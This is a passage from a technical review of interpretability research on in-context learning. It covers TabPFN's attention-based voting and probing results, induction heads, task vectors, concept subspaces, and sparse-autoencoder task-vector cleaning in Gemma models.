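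Their other results make this doubtful. A probe could already read the final answer $z$ at layer 5, so the answer was available no later than the product. Since $a \cdot b = z - c$, a linear probe can recover the product from any layer that holds both $z$ and $c$, even if the network never computed the product as a separate step. With $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, the probe can subtract 1 from 7. The researchers could also read all three inputs from the answer token early in the network.

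An interchange intervention on the product would be a better test, but Aviral Gupta and colleagues leave activation patching to future work. They applied the network's output layer to earlier activations and got the right answer only from around layer 8 onward. The answer therefore seems to be present in TabPFN's activations a few layers before it is in the form the output layer needs.

The probes for coefficients are more directly relevant to learning, because a regression learner has to infer the coefficients from a table. The researchers used $z = \alpha x + \beta y$ and tried two designs. In the first, they gave TabPFN many separate tables, each with its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and trained a single probe on the activations from all of them. The probe did poorly even on its training data. In the second, they merged the tables into one and added a column indicating which pair of coefficients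 applied to each row. Probes trained on activations from this table did well, and their performance rose sharply at layer 6.

The researchers suspect that the successful probes did not decode the coefficients. If the activations show which group a row belongs to, the probe can simply learn that group 1 goes with 3 and group 2 with 5. Testing the probe on groups it had never seen would help settle this. The researchers also report that adding hidden layers to the probes lowered their accuracy, and take this as evidence that TabPFN encodes the values linearly. But a larger probe can also represent a linear relationship, so the decline may only mean that larger probes were harder to train.

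### What the failure means for a fixed dictionary

Each SAE latent has a fixed direction, so an SAE suits variables that the network always stores along the same direction. Suppose TabPFN stores the coefficient $\alpha$ along (1, 0) when it reads one table and along (0, 1) when it reads another. If $\alpha$ is 3 in both tables, the activations are (3, 0) and (0, 3). A latent with the direction (1, 0) would have a value of 3 for the first table and 0 for the second, so nobody could interpret it as $\alpha$, which is the same in both.

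An SAE trained on many tables might then learn a separate latent for each of several directions. Or it might not represent the coefficient at all, and instead represent things that look the same in every table, such as the class of a labelled row. In both cases, its latents would not provide the variable needed for an extracted learning rule.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. To probe across separate tables, the researchers joined the activations of all rows into one very long vector, so the same entry belonged to a different data point in each table. A linear probe with more inputs than training examples can usually fit its training data perfectly, so poor training accuracy may be due to the probe as much as to TabPFN. Averaging the activations over rows would have been a fairer test. TabPFN may also have no coefficients to find, because a network can predict well by comparing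 a new row with the labelled ones.

### A weighted vote over labelled rows

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving a written rule for TabPFN. It studied v2 on 49 classification datasets and found an abrupt change at layer 9. A simple classifier trained on the activations of the labelled rows had a mean accuracy of 0.47 on the other rows at layer 8 and 0.78 at layer 9. On every dataset, attention between rows was most concentrated at layer 9, where it focused on a few labelled rows and the largest weight averaged 0.925.

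Biloš and colleagues propose that TabPFN takes a vote. Each labelled row $i$ votes for its own class with its layer-9 attention weight $a_i$, and the probability of class $k$ is the total weight of its voters:

$$p(k) = \sum_{i:\, y_i = k} a_i$$

If three rows have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and belong to classes A, B and A, class A gets a probability of 0.8. The voting rule's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with TabPFN's, and the rule met all the researchers' criteria for a faithful description on 40 of the 49 datasets. The average correlation was highest with two classes (0.93) and lowest with ten (0.80).

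They also made the layer-9 attention uniform, so that every labelled row had an equal vote. Under the rule, TabPFN should then always choose the most common class. Its accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, which matches the accuracy of always choosing that class. This shows that the layer-9 attention pattern is necessary, though later layers may still contribute when there are many classes.

The rule is incomplete, mainly because it uses attention weights taken from TabPFN and so can't run without the network. A full rule would specify how TabPFN computes which rows are similar. The best predictor of attention that Biloš and colleagues found, the distance between rows' activations at layer 8, explained only about 48% of the variation. The two-line rule that Lutz and colleagues extracted from small classifiers does include a formula for the attention weights. The vote was also less accurate than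 TabPFN, by 5 percentage points on average. Biloš and colleagues say that their rules describe input-output behaviour and are not claims about internal computation.

A comparison with another tabular model, TabICLv2, shows why accuracy alone can't identify the algorithm. TabICLv2 is about as accurate as TabPFN, but its predictions match a different rule, which averages the final activations of each class and picks the class with the nearest average. The vote was 39.5 points less accurate than TabICLv2 when applied to TabICLv2's activations, and the nearest-average rule was 33.1 points less accurate than TabPFN when applied to TabPFN's. An attack designed around the vote did less to distinguish the two models. Flipping the labels of the rows closest to all the others lowered TabPFN's accuracy by 3.7 points and TabICLv2's by 3.3.

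### Interventions on heads and columns

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (June 2026) intervened on individual attention heads in the regression version of TabPFN-2.5, which has 18 layers with three heads each. They used two synthetic tasks: $y = a \cdot b + c$, and the square of the sum of 50 inputs. They removed heads one at a time and patched activations from clean runs into runs with shifted inputs.

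On the product task, removing head 2 in layer 0 had the largest effect, at 0.076 standard deviations. The largest effects for heads 0 and 1 were about 0.015, in layers 13 and 12 respectively. On the 50-input task, removing head 2 in layer 16 had the largest effect, at 0.074, and removing head 2 in layer 0 had an effect of 0.066. Each layer has its own weights, so these are two different components, although the researchers describe them as one head whose dominant layer shifts with the task. A simpler reading is that head 2 in layer 0 matters on both tasks.

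The study also found that, in layer 0, head 0 concentrated its attention about as much as head 2 did, but removing head 0 had almost no effect. Concentrated attention is not enough to show that a head matters, so the uniform-attention experiment on v2 is better evidence for the vote than the sharp attention in layer 9.

Replacing the entire residual stream at any layer with its clean value restored almost 100% of the clean prediction. This would happen however the network stores information, because once every activation at a layer has its clean value, the rest of the network must repeat the clean run. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a highly distributed representation than the researchers suggest.

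The main limitation is that Atharva Gupta and colleagues intervened only on attention between columns. This is a sensible place to look for the multiplication of $a$ and $b$, but TabPFN gets information from the labelled rows through attention between rows. The study therefore provides little evidence about the step in which the network learns from examples.

They also tried steering the model by computing a direction from one set of rows and adding it to the activations of others, which produced almost no improvement. They suggest that TabPFN stores the task in attention patterns that depend on the context, so there is no fixed task direction to add. This is consistent with the failure of the coefficient probes across tables, although the steering result comes from a single task.

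Zhao and colleagues intervened on columns instead of heads. In a single layer of TabPFN v2, they reduced one pair of columns' contribution to the attention between columns by 10% and measured how the model's effective coefficients changed. When the pair included the only relevant column, most of the change was in that pair's own coefficients. In the last layer, the effect on a pair's own coefficients, relative to $c_j$, was 2.3 times as large for relevant pairs as for irrelevant ones. This result would be expected if TabPFN weights columns by relevance, but as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't establish where the network determines which columns are relevant.

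### Twenty-four blocks in TabPFN-3

TabPFN-3 has a weighted vote built into its design. Its last component compares an unlabelled row's final vector with those of the labelled rows and uses the resulting attention weights to combine their labels. Since this readout is already known, the open question is what the 24 blocks before it do to the vectors.

Gong and colleagues examined all 24 blocks on 272 classification datasets. Because every block produces vectors of the same size, they could apply the final vote after any of them. By the tenth block, 72.2% of rows had reached their final predicted class and kept it from then on. The later blocks helped most with ambiguous rows, whose nearest neighbour from another class was relatively close. They also fitted a separate readout to each block, because the final one might not suit vectors from earlier blocks. On 72 datasets, accuracy rose from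 82.2% after the third block to 85.6% after the last.

Most of the useful information is thus available very early, but the vectors keep changing. The number of directions needed to capture 90% of their variation rises in the early blocks, stays high, and then drops near the output. Datasets with a larger drop tended to show a larger increase in class separation, although this is only a correlation.

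Repeating one TabPFN block 24 times worked worse on average than using the original stack. The two should work about equally well if every block applied the same update, as in the simplest gradient-descent construction. In the original network, the ratio of variation between classes to variation within them grew 2.53-fold from the first block to the last, but with a repeated block it fell to 0.84 times its initial value. Shuffling or reversing the blocks also lowered accuracy on most datasets.

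This rules out identical, interchangeable steps. The steps could still share one rule with different settings, such as the separate learning rates in von Oswald and colleagues' account of five-layer regression networks. Gong and colleagues did not test for a specific learning rule.

### Neurons and sparse autoencoders in tabular models

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, searched TabPFN v2 for single neurons that respond to a single concept. They gave it emergency-department records and used diagnostic codes as the concepts. For each code, they ranked all 2,304 neurons by how much information their activations carried about it. A neuron in the top 1% for a code gets a score of −ln 0.01 = 4.6, and one in the top half gets 0.7. A neuron's selectivity for a code is its score for that code divided by the sum of its scores over all codes. For example, a neuron with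 scores of 4.6, 0.7 and 0.7 on three codes has a selectivity of 0.77 for the first.

Most neurons were not selective. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a layer 12 neuron matched to the code for congenital malformations. The best matches were statistically significant on only two of the four prediction tasks, and even these may not carry over to other tables. TabPFN v2 receives columns of numbers without being told what they represent, so a neuron that tracks transport accidents in this table presumably responds to a numerical pattern that could mean something else in another.

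There doesn't seem to be a published study that trains an SAE on TabPFN. Researchers have applied SAEs to other models of tabular or numerical data:

- Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, trained SAEs on summaries of patients produced by medical models. They obtained 627 features from laboratory data, including one for cholestasis, a blockage of bile flow, that predicted later liver cancer.
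- *XNNTab* (2025) uses an SAE to make an ordinary network for tables interpretable, and describes each latent by a rule for the rows that activate it most.
- *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* reports latents that match patterns over time in forecasting models.

These latents describe patients, rows or time series. None of the three studies recovered a rule for learning from labelled examples. The network in *XNNTab* has no such rule in its activations, because it learns its table by ordinary training.

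### How much of the update rule is known

Researchers understand the last step of TabPFN's learning procedure, the readout, much better than the rest. For classification in v2, they have located a layer that the predictions depend on and have a one-line rule that approximates the readout. In TabPFN-3, the readout is known from the model's design. Researchers do not yet have the rule that turns a labelled table into the row similarities that the readout uses. Nobody has swapped a proposed stored variable between two tables and shown that TabPFN's predictions change as a written rule requires. No extracted rule runs without the network's own attention weights.

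The regression tasks of Zhao and colleagues could help, because the ideal values of $c_j$ and $q_j$ are known for every table. The relevance $q_j$ would also suit an SAE better than a coefficient does, because it is never negative, is close to zero for most columns when few of them matter, and means the same thing in every table. If TabPFN represents relevance along the same direction across tables, a single latent could track it. Researchers could then increase that latent's activation for an irrelevant column and check whether the column's coefficient grows towards $\lambda c_j$.

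## Language models: attention heads and subspaces that carry the task

Unlike TabPFN, a language model also handles grammar, facts and formatting, often with the same components. Most researchers who study in-context learning in language models have therefore looked for the attention heads that pass on task information and the residual stream directions that hold it, rather than trying to extract a whole learning rule. Most of this work has not used SAEs.

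### Matching and copying repeated text

The best-understood mechanism copies repeated text. Suppose a story introduces a character as "Mira Voss" and later mentions "Mira" again. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to predict "Voss":

1. In the earlier layer, a head copies information from each token to the next one. The vector at "Voss" now records that "Mira" came before it.
2. In the later layer, a head at the second "Mira" compares the current token with these records. The record at "Voss" matches, so the head attends to "Voss" and copies it, which makes "Voss" more likely as the next token.

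If the match scores 6 and nine other positions each score 0, softmax gives the match 98% of the attention. Elhage and colleagues first described this mechanism in two-layer models without MLP layers. The later head is called an induction head. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) attributes the matching to the head's query and key matrices.

This is a complete but very simple learning rule. The memory records which token came before which, each new token adds a record, and the model reads from the memory by matching and copying. The rule works for names the model has never seen because it doesn't depend on what the tokens mean.

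For the same reason, it can't solve most few-shot prompts. In "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the current token is an arrow, and "cold" and "small" followed the earlier arrows. A head that only matched and copied would promote those two words instead of "slow". With movie reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", it would promote both labels over every other word but wouldn't choose between them.

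Olsson and colleagues claimed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. Part of their evidence came from models with one to three layers. Induction heads appeared in training at the same time as the models became better at using context, and removing the heads made the models worse at it. But they measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A model can do well on that measure by using repeated names and phrases, without learning any task from examples.

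### Task vectors

To complete "fast →" with "slow", a model needs some record that the task is to give opposites. Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues independently found that a single vector can serve as this record, according to Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. It is called a task vector or function vector. For opposites, the procedure of Todd and colleagues is roughly as follows:

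1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of opposites, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer show the task.
3. On the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Add up the averages of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the task vector.

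If the model assigns "slow" a probability of 5% after shuffled examples and 15% when a head's output is replaced with its average, that head scores 0.10 on that prompt.

Researchers test the vector by adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts with shuffled examples or none. When Yin and Steinhardt did this on 40 tasks with shuffled examples, the vectors restored most of the lost accuracy in all of their models except Pythia 2.8B.

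These tests show that the vector is enough to induce the task, but not how the model computes it. Averaging over many prompts also removes details specific to any one set of examples, so a task vector is closer to a typical end state of learning than to the model's memory after two or three pairs. It can't show how the next pair would change that memory.

### Which heads matter for few-shot prompts

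Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which contribute most to task vectors, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify induction heads, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that followed the current one in the first copy.

The top 2% of heads on the two scores barely overlapped, and seven models had no head in both groups. But the scores were correlated, and heads in one group typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score. An experiment that removes induction heads can therefore also remove heads that help write task vectors.

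To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each group while sparing the top heads of the other. Removing induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did in models with more than a billion weights. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, the two groups had similar effects.

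The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers chose them for their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads for their attention pattern. But they selected the heads on 26 tasks and tested them on 19 others, so the result isn't simply due to choosing heads that did well on the test tasks. The earlier measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, gave the opposite ranking in all but the smaller models, so Olsson and colleagues and their critics were largely measuring different abilities.

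The two mechanisms may still be related. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They suggest testing this by suppressing induction heads during training, since the order of appearance alone can't show that one mechanism depends on the other.

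### Heads that recognize labels and heads that choose among them

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) tried to find separate attention heads for the two abilities that Pan and colleagues had distinguished. In their paper, these are recognizing the possible labels and learning which label belongs to which text.

A model's output layer has a direction for every word in its vocabulary, and a head makes a word more likely by writing along that word's direction. The recognition score is the length of the part of a head's output that lies in the space spanned by the label directions. The learning score measures how strongly that part favours the correct label over the wrong ones:

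$$\text{learning score} = \frac{\text{average over wrong labels } y' \text{ of } a \cdot (u_{\text{correct}} - u_{y'})}{\text{recognition score}}$$

Here $a$ is the head's output and $u$ is a label's direction. Suppose "positive" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "negative" has (0, 1, 0), and the correct answer is "positive". A head that writes (2, 2, 1) has a recognition score of 2.83 but a learning score of 0, because it promotes both labels equally. A head that writes (1, −1, 5) scores 1.41 on both measures, which is the highest possible learning score in this example.

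Induction heads resembled recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for recognition but only around the 50% mark for learning, as randomly chosen heads would. This fits the movie-review example, in which copying narrows the options to two labels without deciding between them. It fits less well with the work of Yin and Steinhardt, who found that induction and function-vector scores were correlated but that the top heads of each kind barely overlapped, though Yang and colleagues cite them as finding a strong overlap.

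Yang and colleagues report that ablating the two groups of heads affects recognition and learning separately. In steering experiments, the outputs of recognition heads moved the residual stream towards the label directions, while the outputs of learning heads turned it towards the correct label. These results support the view that the two groups have different functions.

However, the name "task learning" may overstate what the score measures. A head that recognized "wonderful" as positive from pretraining alone would also favour the correct label and score highly. The score doesn't distinguish that head from one that learned the pairing from the prompt, so the claim of task learning depends on the researchers' additional tests with altered examples. Neither score measures how an example changes a head's output.

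### Learning to add a number

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how examples combine. Each prompt contains five examples of adding a constant $k$, such as 5 → 8 and 20 → 23, followed by a new input, such as 40 →. There are 30 tasks, one for each $k$ from 1 to 30. The new input contains no information about $k$, so the model has to infer it from the examples. The model can already add and only has to infer this one number, so this is not learning in the fullest sense.

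The main model, Llama-3-8B-instruct, has 1,024 attention heads and answered 87% of the prompts correctly. Hu and colleagues gave each head a coefficient between 0 and 1 and trained the coefficients so that the weighted sum of the heads' average outputs would work as a task vector. A penalty pushed most coefficients to zero, leaving 33 heads. The unweighted sum of their outputs gave 85% accuracy on prompts without examples. Choosing 33 heads by their individual effects, the method of Todd and colleagues, gave only 31%. Scoring heads one at a time can apparently miss heads that work in combination, which is a reason for caution about the lists of function-vector heads in other studies.

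Many of the 33 heads may only signal that the answer should be a number. To check, Hu and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with averages over all values of $k$, which removes information about $k$ and keeps the rest. Accuracy was still 79% when only three heads, in layers 13 and 15, kept their $k$-specific outputs.

The heads also matter in ordinary prompts, where averaging out their information about $k$ cut accuracy from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to random sets of three drawn from the other 30 heads made almost no difference. But 43% is far above chance for a task with 30 possible constants, so other parts of the model must also carry information about $k$.

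The same procedure worked less well outside the Llama family:

| Model | Accuracy with five examples | Accuracy with a task vector from three heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 87% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-instruct | 50% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 29% |

The two smaller Llama models did better with the vector than with real examples, probably because averaging over 100 prompts gives a cleaner signal than any five examples. Qwen splits numbers into digits, while Llama has a separate token for each number below 100. Hu and colleagues suspect this is why Qwen's heads represent $k$ differently.

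### How the model represents the number

Each of the three heads in the 8-billion-weight model produces a vector with 128 entries, but six directions capture 97% of the variation between tasks. With only those six directions, accuracy was 76%. Within this space, Hu and colleagues found directions along which the value rises and falls like a wave as $k$ increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50.

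A wave with a period of 10, such as $\cos(2\pi k/10)$, has the same value (−0.31) at $k = 7$ and $k = 17$, so it can encode the units digit. A slower wave, such as $\cos(2\pi k/50)$, separates them, with values of 0.64 at 7 and −0.54 at 17. When the researchers removed the directions with periods of 2, 5 and 10, the model got the units digit wrong. Removing the period-2 direction alone had little effect, so the model may not need a separate signal for odd and even. Other researchers have found similar waves in models doing ordinary addition, which suggests that the learner reuses the model's arithmetic instead of having its own representation.

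An attention head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so it splits exactly into the contribution of each one:

$$h = \sum_t a_t\, OV z_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the attention to token $t$, $z_t$ is the vector at that token, and $OV$ is the head's value matrix followed by its output matrix. This holds for every head, but here the contributions were informative. The largest came from the answers in the examples, and the contribution from each answer pointed in the direction for $y_i - x_i$. It did so even when Hu and colleagues mixed examples with different constants. If $s(k)$ is the six-number code for $k$, a head's estimate is therefore approximately

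$$\hat{s} = \sum_i a_i\, s(y_i - x_i)$$

### Is this an update rule?

The formula describes what the heads store and roughly how a new example changes it, which a task vector does not. It leaves out the subtraction $y_i - x_i$, which earlier layers must have done. It also takes the attention weights from the model instead of computing them, as does the voting rule for TabPFN. Hu and colleagues don't describe how later layers combine $\hat{s}$ with the new input to produce the answer, so the formula can't produce answers on its own.

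The formula makes a testable prediction. Suppose a prompt contains one example of adding 3 and one of adding 5, with equal attention to each. Averaging their positions on the period-10 waves gives the position for 4, but the period-2 wave has the same value for 3 and 5, so its average indicates an odd number. No single $k$ has this combination. A model that averaged the numbers first and then encoded the result would have a consistent code for 4. Hu and colleagues used mixed prompts to read the individual signals and did not compare these two rules.

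They also report an effect beyond averaging, which they call self-correction. Over 100 prompts per task, the strengths of the signals at different answers were mostly negatively correlated, so when one example gave a weak signal for the right $k$, others tended to give a stronger one. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that later examples counteract earlier errors.

The data do not fully support that claim. For the strongest head, the reported sums over the ten pairs of examples give an average correlation of about −0.17, which is weak. In Qwen, only one of the three heads showed a clear negative correlation. The measurement also covers only how strongly each signal points to the correct $k$, not whether a later signal opposes a particular mistake. A model that added less when earlier examples had already made $k$ clear would show the same pattern. Corrupting the first example's signal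 and checking how the later ones change would help to separate these explanations.

Evidence from other tasks supports the sum and shows that the weights matter. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found across tasks and models that the task vector from a prompt is approximately a weighted sum of vectors from its individual examples. The weights depend on context, because attention shifts towards examples that are less ambiguous given the earlier ones. For example, if a prompt shows 2 → 4 and then 3 → 6, the first pair could mean doubling or adding two, but the second rules out adding two, so a model that behaved this way would give the second pair more weight.

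Wang and colleagues separated the effect of earlier examples on where heads attend from their effect on what heads copy. The change in attention improved the task vector more consistently, especially when examples were ambiguous. Most of the learning rule may therefore be in the formula for the attention weights. Lutz and colleagues had such a formula for their small classifiers, but nobody has written one down for a language model.

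### Concept subspaces near the output

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for a task subspace across 34 factual relations, such as country to capital. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples and corrupted versions of them, for instance with shuffled answers. They then found the directions in the residual stream at layer 30 of 32 that varied with the target outputs, which gave a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions out of 4,096.

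To test it, they patched only the part of the activation inside the subspace from the clean run into the corrupted run for the same question:

| Patched at layer 30 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% |
| The whole activation | 65.5% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% |
| The remaining 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% |

The clean prompts gave 66.0%, so the subspace restored 20.5 of the 26 points lost, or 78.8%. The researchers also swapped activations between two relations that apply to the same entity, such as a country's capital and its official language. Swapping the subspace made the model give the answer for the other relation 58.8% of the time. Swapping a random subspace of the same size did so 2.3% of the time, and swapping one from an unrelated task 3.3%, about the same as with no intervention, so the effect is specific to these directions.

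It is less clear that the directions encode the task. Two layers before the output, a model asked for the capital of France has probably already computed "Paris", so patching could transfer the answer instead of the relation. The swaps have the same problem, because the donor run used the same entity and a swap could transfer that run's answer. The size of the subspace also suggests that it contains more than the relation, because the method could have found at most 34 directions if the target data had recorded only which of 34 relations applied.

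Researchers could determine whether the subspace carries the relation or the answer by patching its activation from a prompt asking for the capital of Japan into a corrupted prompt about France. An output of "Paris" would mean that the subspace carries the relation, and "Tokyo" would mean that it carries the answer. The task vectors of Hu and colleagues pass a similar test, since the same vector works for all inputs from 1 to 100.

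Tang and colleagues also projected the activations from different sets of examples onto the subspace. The projections varied widely after one example and clustered more tightly after four, with smaller changes up to ten. We would expect this pattern if the model were refining an estimate, but many estimation rules would produce it. The theoretical part of their paper analyses ridge regression within a subspace. They say this analysis does not prove how a transformer works internally, and they don't claim to have recovered a full circuit.

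### Structure that persists between contexts

The examples in a prompt can also change where a model represents concepts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, studied this with a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and must answer "moon". In Llama-3.1 70B, accuracy rose from about 75% with one example to 88% with 24. The activations for different concepts formed a shared subspace from the middle layers onward. With more examples, the relations between concepts became more consistent across sets of examples.

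Their transfer experiment allows for different directions in different contexts. They take the difference between the activations for two concepts in one context, rotate it to fit a second context, and add it there to see whether the model's answer shifts from one concept to the other. They learn the rotation from other concepts. If the difference between "moon" and "star" is (2, 0) in one context, and the second context's axes are turned by 90 degrees, the vector to add is (0, 2).

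Xu and colleagues conclude from their interventions that the model's predictions depend on this subspace and on its internal structure. However, the concept that answers the question moves between contexts, rather than a rule learned from the examples. The study therefore reveals more about how a learned context organizes the residual stream than about how the model learns that context.

### A prototype rule for classification

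In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to naming a learning rule. They wanted labels that a model couldn't guess from pretraining, so they built them from the model's own activations. They chose a direction in its representation of sentences and labelled each sentence by the sign of its projection onto that direction. The model then read sentences with these labels and predicted the next label.

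Eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights learned such labels well when sentences varied a lot along the direction, but poorly when they varied little, even after hundreds of examples. As a model learned, the two classes became more compact and easier to separate in its final layer. Accuracy correlated at 0.83 with a measure of how separable the classes were.

The researchers then compared the models' answers with those of six simple learners that used the same final-layer activations. The best match was a prototype learner, which keeps an average for each class and picks the class whose average is nearest. When the $n$th example of a class arrives, with activation $h$, the average $c$ changes by

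$$c \leftarrow c + \frac{h - c}{n}$$

Suppose the activations are single numbers, with class A at 1, 2 and 9 and class B at 7 and 8. The averages are 4 and 7.5. For a new item at 9.5, the prototype learner chooses B, whose average is closer, while a learner that copies the label of the closest example chooses A. Some of the other learners were more accurate than the language models on the same activations, so getting the right answer doesn't fully explain why the language models match the prototype learner.

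This rule specifies a memory, an update and a readout, but it needs activations from the language model's final layer. The earlier layers have already changed those activations in response to the examples, and that change may be most of the learning. The final activation for a new sentence may also already contain the model's answer. Xiong and colleagues describe the behaviour as "prototype-like" and say the account may be incomplete or specific to these tasks. They do not identify which circuits would carry out the update.

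### What an SAE would add

An SAE trained on one layer decomposes the vector at one position at a time. At the final arrow of an addition prompt, it could at best indicate that the model has inferred $k = 3$. It couldn't show that the first example contributed most of the signal, because the heads have already added the contributions together. It would also miss any part of the task that the model stores at other positions. Splitting a head's output by token directly shows how much each token contributed, and ablating the head shows whether the model relies on it.

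Subspaces also work well for quantities that change smoothly. A point on a wave needs only two signed numbers, whereas an SAE might split the wave among several latents, each responding to a range of $k$.

The subspace methods require researchers to choose the tasks in advance. Hu and colleagues found their six directions by comparing 30 known values of $k$, and Tang and colleagues used known target outputs. An SAE needs no such list and might reveal a variable that nobody had thought to vary. It also gives individual directions, which is why researchers have used SAE latents to break up task vectors in Gemma 2B. A subspace's axes can be rotated without changing what it contains, so Hu and colleagues had to fit waves to their subspace before they could interpret its directions.

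Researchers can combine the two approaches. Before its ReLU, an SAE latent is a weighted sum of the entries in the activation vector, so they can split its value among the heads that wrote to that vector, and then among the examples those heads read. For a latent that represents "opposites", this would show how much of its value came directly from "hot → cold" and how much from "big → small", but it would not count effects that passed through other layers.

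## Gemma 2B: sparse autoencoder features for detecting and executing a task

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to break task vectors into interpretable latents, then looked for the earlier latents that activate them. They worked mainly with Gemma 1 2B, an 18-layer Google language model. For every layer, they trained one SAE on the residual stream, another on the attention output, and a transcoder for the MLP.

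The researchers used 23 tasks, including giving opposites, translating single words, changing the tense of verbs, naming a country's capital and picking the first item from a list. Each prompt starts with the instruction "Follow the pattern:" and then lists pairs on separate lines, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", ending with an incomplete pair such as "fast →". To get a task vector, they averaged the residual stream at the arrows over many prompts for one task. The vectors worked best in the middle layers, and they chose layer 12.

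### Why an SAE fails on a task vector

Passing the task vector through the SAE for its layer activated more than ten latents on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector had noticeably less effect on the model's answers than the original. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, an earlier post from the same project, describes a worse case in Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-weight model, where the SAE returned about 100 latents and the rebuilt vector for translating English to Spanish hardly worked.

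The SAE was trained on individual activations, and an average of many activations is unlike those inputs. Suppose that at the last arrow of each of ten prompts, a latent for opposites is active at 4 and a latent for that prompt's last word is active at 5. Each activation has only two active latents, but if the ten last words are all different, the average has eleven, with opposites at 4 and each word at 0.5.

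A related problem affects steering vectors made by subtracting activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) finds that such vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations and lack the default components that every activation contains. Lengthening the vector doesn't restore those components. A task vector is an average rather than a difference, so it should keep the default components, and mixing is probably the bigger problem.

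Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried encoding each activation separately and then averaging the latents. As a starting point for their method, this worked about as well as encoding the average activation. The SAE was trained on single activations, so some of the clutter seems to come from the averaging.

A better solver might still have found a short description of the vector. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes inference-time optimization, which keeps the SAE's directions, discards the encoder and calculates how much of each direction to use for each vector. The solver, called gradient pursuit, adds directions until it reaches a chosen number. If limited to one direction, it would correctly describe the vector (0, 1) with latent 3 alone, whereas the miniature SAE's encoder also activated latent 2.

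In a one-layer language model, Google DeepMind found that using this solver instead of the encoder usually preserved more of the model's performance with the same number of latents. But when Kharlapenko and colleagues applied it to task vectors, they couldn't get a short list of latents that kept most of the vector's effect. The solver chooses directions that account for as much of the vector as possible, and a latent can make up a large part of a task vector without contributing to the task. In some of the Phi-3 examples, the 30 or so largest latents were ones that are active on most text.

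### Task vector cleaning

Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore chose latents by their effect on the model's answers. Their method, task vector cleaning, works as follows:

1. Average the residual stream at the arrows of 16 prompts with 16 examples each, and encode the result with the SAE. This gives a starting weight for every latent.
2. Decode the weights into a vector and add it at the arrow of prompts that have no examples, such as "fast →".
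3. Measure how well the model predicts the right answers on 24 such prompts.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty on their total size, and return to step 2.
5. Stop once the number of nonzero weights has stayed the same for 50 rounds.

If $\theta$ is the list of weights, the loss in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

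The first term is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. It is 3.0 when that probability is 5% and 0.69 when it is 50%. The second term is $\lambda$ times the sum of the sizes of the weights. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a latent with a weight of 5 adds 0.05 to the loss. Removing that latent lowers the total loss if the prediction loss rises by only 0.02, but raises the total loss if the prediction loss rises by 0.4.

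Cleaning removed about 70% of the active latents in Gemma 1 2B and kept the vector's effect on the loss. In tests with the larger Gemma 2 models, it removed 50% to 80%. For most tasks in Gemma 1 2B, 5 to 15 latents remained at layer 12, few enough for a person to look at each one.

The method is also a kind of training, which makes its results harder to interpret. Cleaned vectors often work better than the originals, and they work in early layers where the originals don't. In Phi-3, a vector for translating single words into Spanish gave a loss of 18.1 on whole sentences, and cleaning reduced it to 14.7. These improvements might come from removing clutter or from something useful that the optimizer added. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* rates the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low. It also warns of a possible illusion, in which a vector produces the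 right answers through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

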